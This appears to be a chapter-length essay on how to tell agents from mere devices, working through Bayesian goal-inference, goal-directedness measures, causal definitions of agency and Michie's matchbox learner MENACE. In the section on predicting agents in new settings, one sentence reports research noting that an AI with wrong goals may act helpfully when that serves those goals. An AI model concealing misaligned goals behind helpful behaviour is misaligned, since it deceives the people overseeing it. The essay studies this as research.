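- The Go program AlphaGo includes a policy network, which maps positions to moves. It plays well even without searching ahead. Its rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but its goal is simply to win at Go.

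The policy network is purely reactive, with a fixed mapping like a thermostat's, but it is easiest to describe by its goal. A system can therefore follow fixed rules and still be an agent in this sense. However, a goal that is easy to state can be hard to use for prediction. Someone who knows that AlphaGo's goal is to win still has to work out which moves are good.

### The calculation

Orseau and colleagues begin with a set of possible device descriptions. Each description d assigns a probability to the actions we observed, given the inputs. They give each one a weight w and add up the results:

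M_device = sum of w_d × P(actions | inputs, d)

They calculate M_agent in the same way, using a set of possible goals. Before seeing any actions, they treat "device" and "agent" as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives

P(agent | actions, inputs) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

An "ε-greedy" model allows for agents that make mistakes. The agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and one of the others with probability ε. Since the observer does not know ε, the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1.

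Suppose a system makes 19 moves, each the only best move for the same goal. The average of (1 − ε)^19 over all values of ε is 1/20. With four equally likely goals, M_agent is at least 1/80. Choosing randomly among four directions would produce the same 19 moves with a probability of about 1 in 275 billion.

### Six paths

The experiment used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so the experiment tested how the method classifies paths, not whether it can discover the program that produced them.

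In the device descriptions, the next move depends only on the last move and what is directly in front of the triangle: a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. This gives 24 possible situations and 4^24 (about 2.8 × 10^14) possible fixed rules. Because the rule isn't known in advance, each move has a probability of 1/4 the first time a situation occurs. If the triangle makes the same move in that situation every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, and so on. The agent descriptions have only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

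We can roughly reproduce the result for a triangle that runs in circles for 25 steps. If it turns at every step in open space, it meets four situations, one for each direction of its last move. One situation occurs seven times and the others six times each. The moves made over six visits to a situation have a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84, and those made over seven visits have a probability of 1/120. Multiplying the probabilities for all four situations gives about 1 in 71 million.

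These probabilities are tiny, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each one. A lower score means a better prediction. A probability of 1 in 71 million gives a score of 18.1, close to the 18.01 they report.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
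| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight path, the agent score is lower by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the actions are e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent descriptions. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 944/945, or about 0.999. The roundabout route takes 66 steps when 36 would be enough, but the triangle still counts as an agent because few paths reach that balloon at all.

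The random mover is the least predictable of all, yet it gets a 0.92 probability of being a device, only because the device descriptions predict its moves slightly less badly than the agent descriptions do. Both do worse than giving every move a probability of 1/4, which would produce a score of 138.6 for its 100 moves.

The total scores depend on the length of the path, so we divide by the number of steps to compare how predictable the paths are. With the better description, the score per step is 0.72 for running in circles, 1.09 for the roundabout route and 1.42 for random moves. The agent's score falls between those of the two devices, so no single threshold of predictability could produce the same classification.

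But the choice of goals limits what the experiment shows. Orseau and colleagues note that someone might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", though this was not one of the four goals. The device description therefore predicted the triangle's movement better than the idea that it was heading for a balloon, which hardly anyone would have suggested.

### The cost of a description

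The grid experiment used small sets of descriptions. In theory, we could include every device that a computer program can describe, and give each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. This favours short programs but ignores how long they take to run. As Orseau and colleagues point out, it also limits how strongly the evidence can ever favour the agent view:

1. Write an interpreter, a program that takes any goal and works out the best action. Suppose it is c bits long.
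2. Add a goal to the interpreter. The result maps inputs to actions, so it is a device description, and it is only c bits longer than the goal.
3. The device descriptions therefore give any sequence of actions at least 2^−c times the probability that the agent descriptions give it.
4. The probability of "agent" can never exceed 2^c / (2^c + 1).

If the interpreter were only 10 bits long, this limit would be about 0.999, however long we watched. A realistic interpreter would be much longer and the limit much closer to 1, but the agent view's advantage would still stop growing at some point.

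The argument assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, because an interpreter may have to examine a vast number of possible futures before each action. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider the "speed prior", which gives slow programs less weight. A device description that contains a planner then gets less weight because planning takes time, so the limit becomes much weaker.

This creates the opposite problem. Almost everything might now look like an agent, because agent descriptions still aren't penalized for planning and a goal can be as odd as "do whatever this device would do". The researchers suggest compensating by giving goals a weight of, for example, 2^−2ℓ. They did not test this, and a different penalty could change the result in close cases.

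Which description is better can also depend on what the predictor already has. Suppose it takes 100 million bits to write down the weights of a Go network, and that predicting its moves from its goal takes one more bit per move than running the network. Over a few games, the goal gives a much shorter description. After 100 million moves, the weights start to give the shorter one, although the network hasn't changed. Someone who already has a copy of the network doesn't need to write down the weights, and can predict every move exactly from the start.

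The predictability test assumes an observer who knows the system's rules. If only accuracy counted, this observer would classify every deterministic system as a device. A goal-based description can beat an exact copy of the system only by requiring less computation.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett, but they measure goal-directedness on a scale instead of choosing between two categories. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

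MEG = average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)], added up over all decisions

Here n is the number of available actions, and p is the probability that the goal-based model assigns to the action the system takes. The model can represent any level of skill, from always choosing well to choosing at random, and the calculation uses the level that predicts best. At each level, the model is as random as possible, so it assumes nothing about the system except its goal and skill.

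In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

| What the mouse does | Can we predict it if we see the cheese? | MEG for getting the cheese |
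|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | Yes | 0.69 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | Mostly | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | No | 0 |
| Always goes left | Yes | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | Yes | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left, an added example, is perfectly predictable, but it goes towards the cheese only half the time, so knowing where the cheese is does not help us predict it. MEG therefore depends on why we can predict a system as well as how accurately. A mouse that always avoids cheese does seem to care about it, though its score in the last row may seem odd. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

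Random jitter in a motor would usually lower the simulated walker's MEG, although it would have given the walker more "agency" under the conditions of Hafez and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a goal, a cliff and wind that sometimes blew the player off course. When they raised the probability of making a wrong move from 10 to 50 per cent, MEG for the game's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2.

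The researchers also enlarged the goal from one square to four, which made it easier to reach and cut the MEG of an optimal player from 37.8 to 18.9. When more ways of playing succeed, success is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for the goal. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best fitted the player's behavior, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it still looked as if it was pursuing a narrow goal.

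MEG compares a goal's predictions only with random guessing. A thermostat that always made the best choice for keeping a room warm would get the highest possible score for that goal, even if a simple rule predicted its behaviour just as well. The score also depends on which variables we choose. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if its goal can be to perform the actions it performs, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

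### From old situations to new ones

A goal we attribute to a system can predict its behavior very well in the situations we have seen and still fail in a new one. Suppose a triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon in one corner of the grid. Its goal could be to reach the balloon or to reach that corner, and either goal could produce the same moves. If we then move the balloon, the triangle will follow it only if its goal was to reach the balloon.

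Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much we can infer about a system's choices in a new setting. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a model of what causes what in the world.
- In the setting where we observed it, this model correctly predicts the effects of every available action. They call this "grounding".
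- The system always chooses the action that its model rates highest.
- We can observe the result it is trying to maximise.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support to the first assumption. It proves that, in fully observed environments, sufficiently general agents have a world model encoded in their policies. It does not prove that they use the model to plan.

Bellot and colleagues call a system "weakly predictable" in a new setting if we can rule out at least one of its possible actions, and "strongly predictable" if we can rule out all but one. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The AI has learned how well each works in the observed patients. Now it has to treat people who also take a drug that moves their blood pressure into a range seen in only 40 per cent of those patients.

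Counting each group as a share of all patients, the data show that 20 per cent were in this range and would recover with A, and 40 per cent were in it and would recover with B. The other 60 per cent were outside the range, so the data do not show how they would respond inside it. All of them might recover, or none:

| Treatment | Lowest possible recovery rate | Highest possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
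| A | 20% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 100% |

B could therefore be up to 80 percentage points better than A, or up to 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the observations equally well. In one, 80 per cent recover with B and 20 per cent with A. In the other, 40 per cent recover with B and 80 per cent with A. The AI would choose B if it had learned the first model and A if it had learned the second. We can't rule out either choice, even though we know exactly what the AI is trying to achieve.

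In this simple case, we can rule out A only if

P(in range and recovers with B) − P(in range and recovers with A) > 1 − P(in range)

Here the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. If 90 per cent of the observed patients had been in the range, the right side would be 0.1, so the same difference between the treatments would be enough to predict B. The new setting has to resemble the old one closely enough.

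Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, but not how, we can't rule out any action, whatever data we have. Data from several settings can narrow the range of possibilities. Weaker assumptions widen it, and when they allowed the AI's model to be slightly wrong, B could be up to 55 points worse than A instead of 40. If the AI's real goal has no known connection to the result we measure, we can't learn anything from its behaviour about its choice in the new setting. This matters because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with the wrong goals may still behave helpfully when that serves those goals.

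The predictability test still fails despite these limits. They apply only to people who have just watched the system. Someone with a copy of the medical AI could give it the new patients' details and see which treatment it chose. Device descriptions also predict poorly in new situations. In the grid experiment, a device description gives each move a probability of 1/4 in a situation that has not occurred before, while a goal-based description can still predict a route across an unfamiliar map if the goal is right.

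### Recognising an agent by comparison with oneself

In August 2026, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, proposed that an AI system could look for agents by using its own decision-making as a guide. This was inspired by the psychological theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. The system watches the world and tries to predict what happens next as follows:

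1. It estimates how the world looks to a possible agent.
2. It predicts what each available action would lead to.
3. It estimates how much the agent would value each result, and so how likely each action is.
4. It combines these into a prediction of the next state, compares it with what happens, and adjusts its estimates.

The system starts with the networks of an agent that has already learned another task, and training penalises large changes to those networks. Training also penalises predictions that spread probability over many actions. Unlike most methods for inferring goals, the system does not need a record of which actions the observed agent took.

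Kuhn and colleagues tested this in a 15-by-15 grid. The system began with networks trained to collect food. It then watched an "expert" that had learned to reach the lower-left edge, while a decoy moved at random. The test was to play the expert's game itself. Averaged over five runs, the system did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and approached the expert's score.

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the system implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy, since it learned to imitate the expert. But random motion is the easiest decoy to reject, because nobody can predict it. A decoy that ran in circles or followed walls would better test whether the system recognises agents or just finds the more predictable object. They also report no comparison with a system that starts from untrained networks, so it is unclear how much the agent's own experience helped. They acknowledge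 that they tried only one decoy in a small, fully visible grid, and that they chose a starting agent similar in structure to the expert.

In this experiment, as in Orseau and colleagues' grid, the random mover is the one that does not count as an agent. A test that treated unpredictability as the mark of agency would have wrongly identified it as the agent.

### Does it all depend on the observer?

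All these methods leave choices to the observer, such as which goals to consider and how heavily to penalise a long description. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. To call something an agent, we have to decide where its boundary is, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively.

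Dennett had already discussed a version of this objection. If the Martian physicists can predict us without mentioning beliefs or desires, do we have any from their point of view? He replied that they would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless different finger movements and sounds would have the same effect on the market. A list of particle positions does not show that these are all ways of ordering those shares. Dennett argued that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it works is an objective fact.

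Whether the triangle that switches balloons counts as an agent depends on which agent descriptions the observer allows. When agents could have only one goal for the whole path, the agent score was 92.14, against 64.49 for a device, so the triangle counted as a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, because people often do. For the same path, the agent score fell to 30.30, and the triangle counted as an agent with near certainty.

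The description with changing goals predicts the triangle's path far better than the other two, so an observer who had all three would have a good reason to prefer it. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could become a principle for choosing between points of view, although they leave the details to future work. Such a choice would still be provisional, because the device descriptions in the experiment could use only the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it, and one that could use its position might predict better.

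A harder objection comes from *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), which points out that predicting behaviour with the intentional stance is different from finding out what causes it. An experimenter steering the triangle by hand could have produced both the circles and the straight path to the balloon, yet the calculation would classify the triangle as a device in the first case and an agent in the second. To find out what was choosing the moves, we would have to change something, such as the position of a balloon, and see whether the path changed too. Definitions of agency based on adaptation use this idea.

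## A matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses: adaptation as the test

According to definitions of agency based on adaptation, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Machines that learn are the obvious candidates, and one of the simplest is a collection of matchboxes whose full instructions fit on a page.

### How MENACE learns

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, built the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or MENACE, around 1960. It plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and always moves first. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, counted 287 matchboxes, one for each position the machine can face, treating rotations and mirror images as the same position. A 2016 copy described on the website *MENACE* has 304.

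Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. A person finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it, and a V-shaped partition catches one bead, whose colour determines the move. After the game, the person adjusts every box that MENACE used:

- After a win, add three beads of the colour it drew.
- After a draw, add one bead of that colour.
- After a loss, take away the bead it drew.

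The box for the first move starts with four beads of each colour. Boxes for the second, third and fourth moves start with three, two and one. Suppose MENACE has three different moves to choose from at its first turn, four at its second and five at its third. One game then changes the chance of repeating each move as follows:

| Box | Before the game | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
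| First move | 4 of 12 beads (33%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Second move | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 of 13 (31%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Third move | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Later moves change more because Michie thought they usually affected the result more. In a new box for the fourth move, a single loss removes the losing move for good.

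Michie also wrote a computer version with a slightly different way of adjusting the odds. When two learners played each other, both were close to expert level after a few hundred games. Against an opponent who moved at random, the program improved but never became infallible. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were too strong and led the program to "premature conclusions".

Someone who knows the bead counts can give the exact odds of MENACE's next move, but not the move itself, because shaking the box chooses the bead at random. If we chose beads using a list of random numbers prepared in advance, we could replay a whole tournament exactly. MENACE would learn the same way in both cases.

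### Three views of the same boxes

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define an agent by three abilities. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system has these abilities depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features the observer takes into account. They use MENACE as an example:

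| What the observer sees | Does MENACE change its rules? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| One game | There is no way to tell | No |
| A long series of games | Yes, it plays differently as it learns | Yes |
| The games, the beads and the instructions | No, it follows a fixed procedure | No |

An observer who sees only the games would describe MENACE with a rule that changes from one game t to the next:

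move = f_t(position, chance)

An observer who also sees the beads can use a single rule for every game:

move = F(position, beads, chance)

Both descriptions are correct. A change that looks like a new rule in the first is a new value for one of the inputs in the second. Floridi and Sanders similarly conclude that learning software is an agent at a level of abstraction that hides its code but not at one that reveals it.

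This is probably the best philosophical case for thinking that knowing the rules removes agency. It makes clear what the observer is supposed to know, which the UK definition of an automated system did not. It is also right that we can often describe the same change as either a change of rule or a change of memory. If a policy maps everything a system has received and done to its next move, MENACE has had the same policy since its first game.

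But in this account, predictable output is not what makes agency disappear. An observer who can see the beads still can't tell which one will come out, while someone who has watched only the games can forecast fairly safely that MENACE will lose less often. More information can also count in favour of agency, since MENACE is an agent to someone who has seen hundreds of games but not to someone who has seen only one.

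The main objection is that the account seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. If a company published the code of a spam filter that learns, the filter would stop being an agent for everyone who read the code, although it would still sort emails in the same way. A neuroscientist who understood exactly how brains learn might have to stop regarding people as agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) also asks whether a designer could stop being responsible for an agent that changes its own programming. This question is awkward for the account because the designer can read the code, and at that level the system is not an agent.

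Floridi and Sanders could reply that we choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, and that some levels suit that purpose better than others. Michie knew everything about the beads but could still describe MENACE as a player that improves, just as an economist can describe shoppers without mentioning neurons. This is a good answer to the charge of ignorance, but it also means that Michie's knowledge of the rules only gave him another way to describe MENACE and did not remove its agency.

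### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. This definition does not depend on hiding the rules. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would choose a different price if it knew that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The method of Orseau and colleagues might classify the rock as an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does.

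The definition uses causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent. The cheese is on the right with 90 per cent probability and otherwise on the left. The ordinary variables are the mouse's decision D, its position X and its reward U, with arrows D → X → U.

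Each variable also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing, X̃ is the chance of slipping, and Ũ is the chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should go right. If we change Ũ so that the cheese is usually on the left, or X̃ so that the mouse usually slips, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about either change will switch, which gives the arrows Ũ → D̃ and X̃ → D̃.

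The discovery procedure looks for arrows like these by experiment:

1. Hold every variable fixed except two. Change one of them and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow, and repeat this for every pair.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response continues when the variable whose mechanism we changed no longer affects anything else. The mouse stops caring about ice if its position has no effect on getting cheese, so its position is only a means. It still cares where the cheese is.
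3. Check whether the response stops when the responding variable no longer has any effects. If the mouse's choice made no difference to its position, it would have no reason to adapt its choice to anything.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable that responds a decision and the variable it responds to a goal. If no arrow passes, the graph contains no agent.

Controlling so many variables would be difficult outside a simulation. In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post about the paper, co-author Tom Everitt wrote that the paper's main value was to clarify concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant".

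### MENACE under different rules

We can apply the procedure to MENACE by changing which lines of three win. Suppose MENACE plays O and has to move in this position:

```
O O X
X O .
X . .
```

If only diagonals win, MENACE should play in the bottom right corner. If only rows and columns win, it should play in the middle of the bottom row. In either case, a competent opponent can force a draw if MENACE plays anywhere else. The winning move therefore adds three beads and the others add one, so if the position keeps occurring, most of the beads in the box will eventually be the winning move's colour. Changing the set of winning lines changes MENACE's rule for choosing moves, so we draw an arrow from the winning lines to the rule.

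Suppose the person running the machine ignores the bead and puts each O in a random free square. The beads would then have no effect on the result, so changing the winning lines would no longer favour any colour. MENACE's rule therefore responds to the winning lines because its moves affect the result. By this definition, the boxes together with the procedure for adjusting them are an agent whose goal is a good result.

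MENACE fits the theory only roughly. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct graph if, among other conditions, each agent always makes the best choice and does not switch between equally good options for no reason. MENACE can settle on a move too early, so it doesn't always meet these conditions. The procedure also treats two agents with the same goal as a single agent.

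This definition does not depend on predictability. Someone who has read Michie's instructions can work out that the beads will adapt to new winning lines, and MENACE is still an agent for that person. In the ideal case covered by the proof, a lone agent always chooses what is best for its goal and breaks ties in a fixed order. Anyone who knows its circumstances, its goal and that order could predict its rule exactly, given enough computing power. If this definition is right, a system can be both an agent and fully predictable, which contradicts claim 2 of the predictability test.

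### When the learning stops

Suppose MENACE learns for 1,000 games in which only diagonals win, and then its operator stops adjusting the beads. If we change the rules so that only rows and columns win, MENACE will keep playing for diagonals. If we had made the same change before the first game, it would have learned to play for rows and columns. Whether MENACE adapts therefore depends on when we make the change.

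Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a policy is chosen from changes made afterwards, and for a frozen policy, they ask which system we mean. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

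This is consistent, but neither system quite matches the usual idea of an agent. If we look only at the frozen policy, a simulated walker that runs towards a target isn't an agent, however skilfully it corrects its balance. If we include the creation process, almost every tool passes the test. A hammer's designers would have shaped it differently if nails worked differently, so the hammer and its designers together count as an agent. That is unsurprising, since the designers are agents by themselves, but it doesn't help us distinguish hammers from assistants.

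MENACE's predictability can change independently of whether it adapts, so becoming more predictable may not be what turned it from an agent into a tool when it was frozen. MENACE can be replayed exactly while it is still learning if it uses a prepared list of random numbers. Once frozen, it no longer adapts, but its individual moves are still unpredictable if its owner shakes the boxes.

### Adapting with fixed weights

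A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but unlike the frozen MENACE, it can still adapt to a change in what its actions do. Suppose the shop's model is handling complaints in a loop, and a programmer accidentally swaps two of its tools, so that "refund" sends a replacement and "replace" pays a refund. The model calls "refund", reads that a replacement is on its way, and uses "replace" when the next customer wants money back.

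Whether this counts depends on how we set up the experiment. Kenton and colleagues describe a change of mechanism as one that lasts over many rounds, so that the system can learn from earlier ones. If each customer is a round and the model keeps a record of earlier customers, its rule for the next customer changes, and it can pass the test. If the shop deletes the record after each customer, the model has to discover the swap again every time.

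MENACE shows why fixed weights don't settle whether a language model can adapt. Michie's instructions never change either, but the beads do, and they play much the same role as the model's record. Anyone who says that a language model can't adapt because its weights are fixed should say the same of MENACE because its instructions are fixed. A thermostat has nothing comparable to the beads. If its heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would leave it on indefinitely.

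Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the same definition but make agency a matter of degree. A system needs to act towards an objective, represent what its actions lead to, and adapt when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes. They call a language model's adaptation "contextual" because it uses the conversation without changing the model's parameters. A robotic gripper that updates its policy has "parametric" adaptation, and humans have "reflective" adaptation because they can change how they learn, while the thermostat doesn't adapt at all. The only prediction in this account is the system's own, about what its actions will do, so whether we can predict the system doesn't affect its degree of agency.

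### Does the frame bring ignorance back?

The experiment on the language model required a choice about what counts as a change of rule, and Abel and colleagues argue that every test of adaptation requires such a choice. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, because different inputs produce different outputs, but not if only a change in the mapping from inputs to outputs counts. The paper quotes the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

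MENACE's boundary is just as unclear. A person has to shake the boxes and replace the beads. If we draw the boundary around the boxes alone, that person looks like the source of the action. If we include the person, the system can learn but contains a human being. Kenton and colleagues also accept that their results depend on which variables we include in the graph. If we left out the result of the game, the final board would look like MENACE's goal.

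This dependence on a frame is less troubling than dependence on ignorance, because once we have chosen the boundary, the variables and how long a change lasts, the experiment gives the same answer no matter who knows the rules. For Abel and colleagues, prediction could matter only as a way to choose between frames.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of perspective instead of the system itself. They look at how a system processes information and divide systems into three classes:

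- Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules.
- Class III systems change those rules as a result of their own activity.

A system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that alone is not enough. The classification has the same problem as before, because MENACE is in Class III if the bead counts are part of its rules and in Class II if they are part of its memory. Even the thermostat is hard to place, since Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, usually another name for the same thing, in Class II.

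Their criterion doesn't depend on whether we can predict a system's output. They do ask whether someone who knows how a system works could recover its input from its output, apart from noise, and they say this is possible for Class I. But recovering the input is different from predicting the output. A machine that adds up a shopping bill is completely predictable, although nobody can work out the individual prices from the total.

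### Tests by intervention in 2026

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, puts prediction back into the definition, but the system does the predicting. One part of a small neural network predicts the next signal from the network's internal state and its latest action, and another part does so without being told the action. "Agency gain" is the difference between their errors:

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

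To check that the action matters, Ye replaces it with zero in the first predictor's input, while the real action still affects the signal. If the predictor's error rises significantly, the system has agency over that signal.

Ye trained networks to keep a readable record of whether they were currently acting, then removed the part of the training that encouraged this. When the networks' actions came from their own internal state, the record was still correct 94.9 per cent of the time. When random noise with similar statistics replaced those actions, accuracy fell to 53.9 per cent, close to chance. This suggests that a network keeps track of its own actions when doing so helps it predict what happens next.

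But agency gain does not require a goal. If we attached two such predictors to the dial that someone turns by rolling a die, and counted the roll as the dial's action, the gain would be large. If an action follows entirely from an internal state available to both predictors, the second can in principle compute the action from that state, and the gain falls to zero. The conditions proposed by Hafez and colleagues had much the same problem with deterministic policies.

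LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measure causes without using prediction. They study rows of cells like those of Rule 110 and call one part of the row the possible agent and the rest its environment. They flip one cell and see which others change. If the rules are deterministic, a cell receives one bit of information when its later value depends on whether they made the flip, and none when it doesn't. The flip matters because two things can predict each other without either affecting the other, for example if both respond to the same cause.

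They prove that a regulator needs this kind of information to deal with challenges it can't foresee and that require different responses. But the information doesn't guarantee the right response. Suppose a switch must be up when a light is green and down when it is red. A controller that always gets this right and one that always gets it backwards both receive and pass on exactly one bit. LuValle and colleagues construct controllers like these, which have identical information measurements but opposite results, and conclude that causal influence alone does not measure agency.

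Under other recent proposals, adaptation isn't enough for agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* requires an agent to determine its own goals, which MENACE doesn't do, since it would learn to lose if the person running it rewarded losses. *Active Inference* (2026) requires actions that are intentional, rational and explainable, meaning that the agent's beliefs and desires cause them. On that view, knowing why a system acts is part of the evidence that it is an agent, but under the predictability test, understanding it well enough to predict it would show that it is only a tool.
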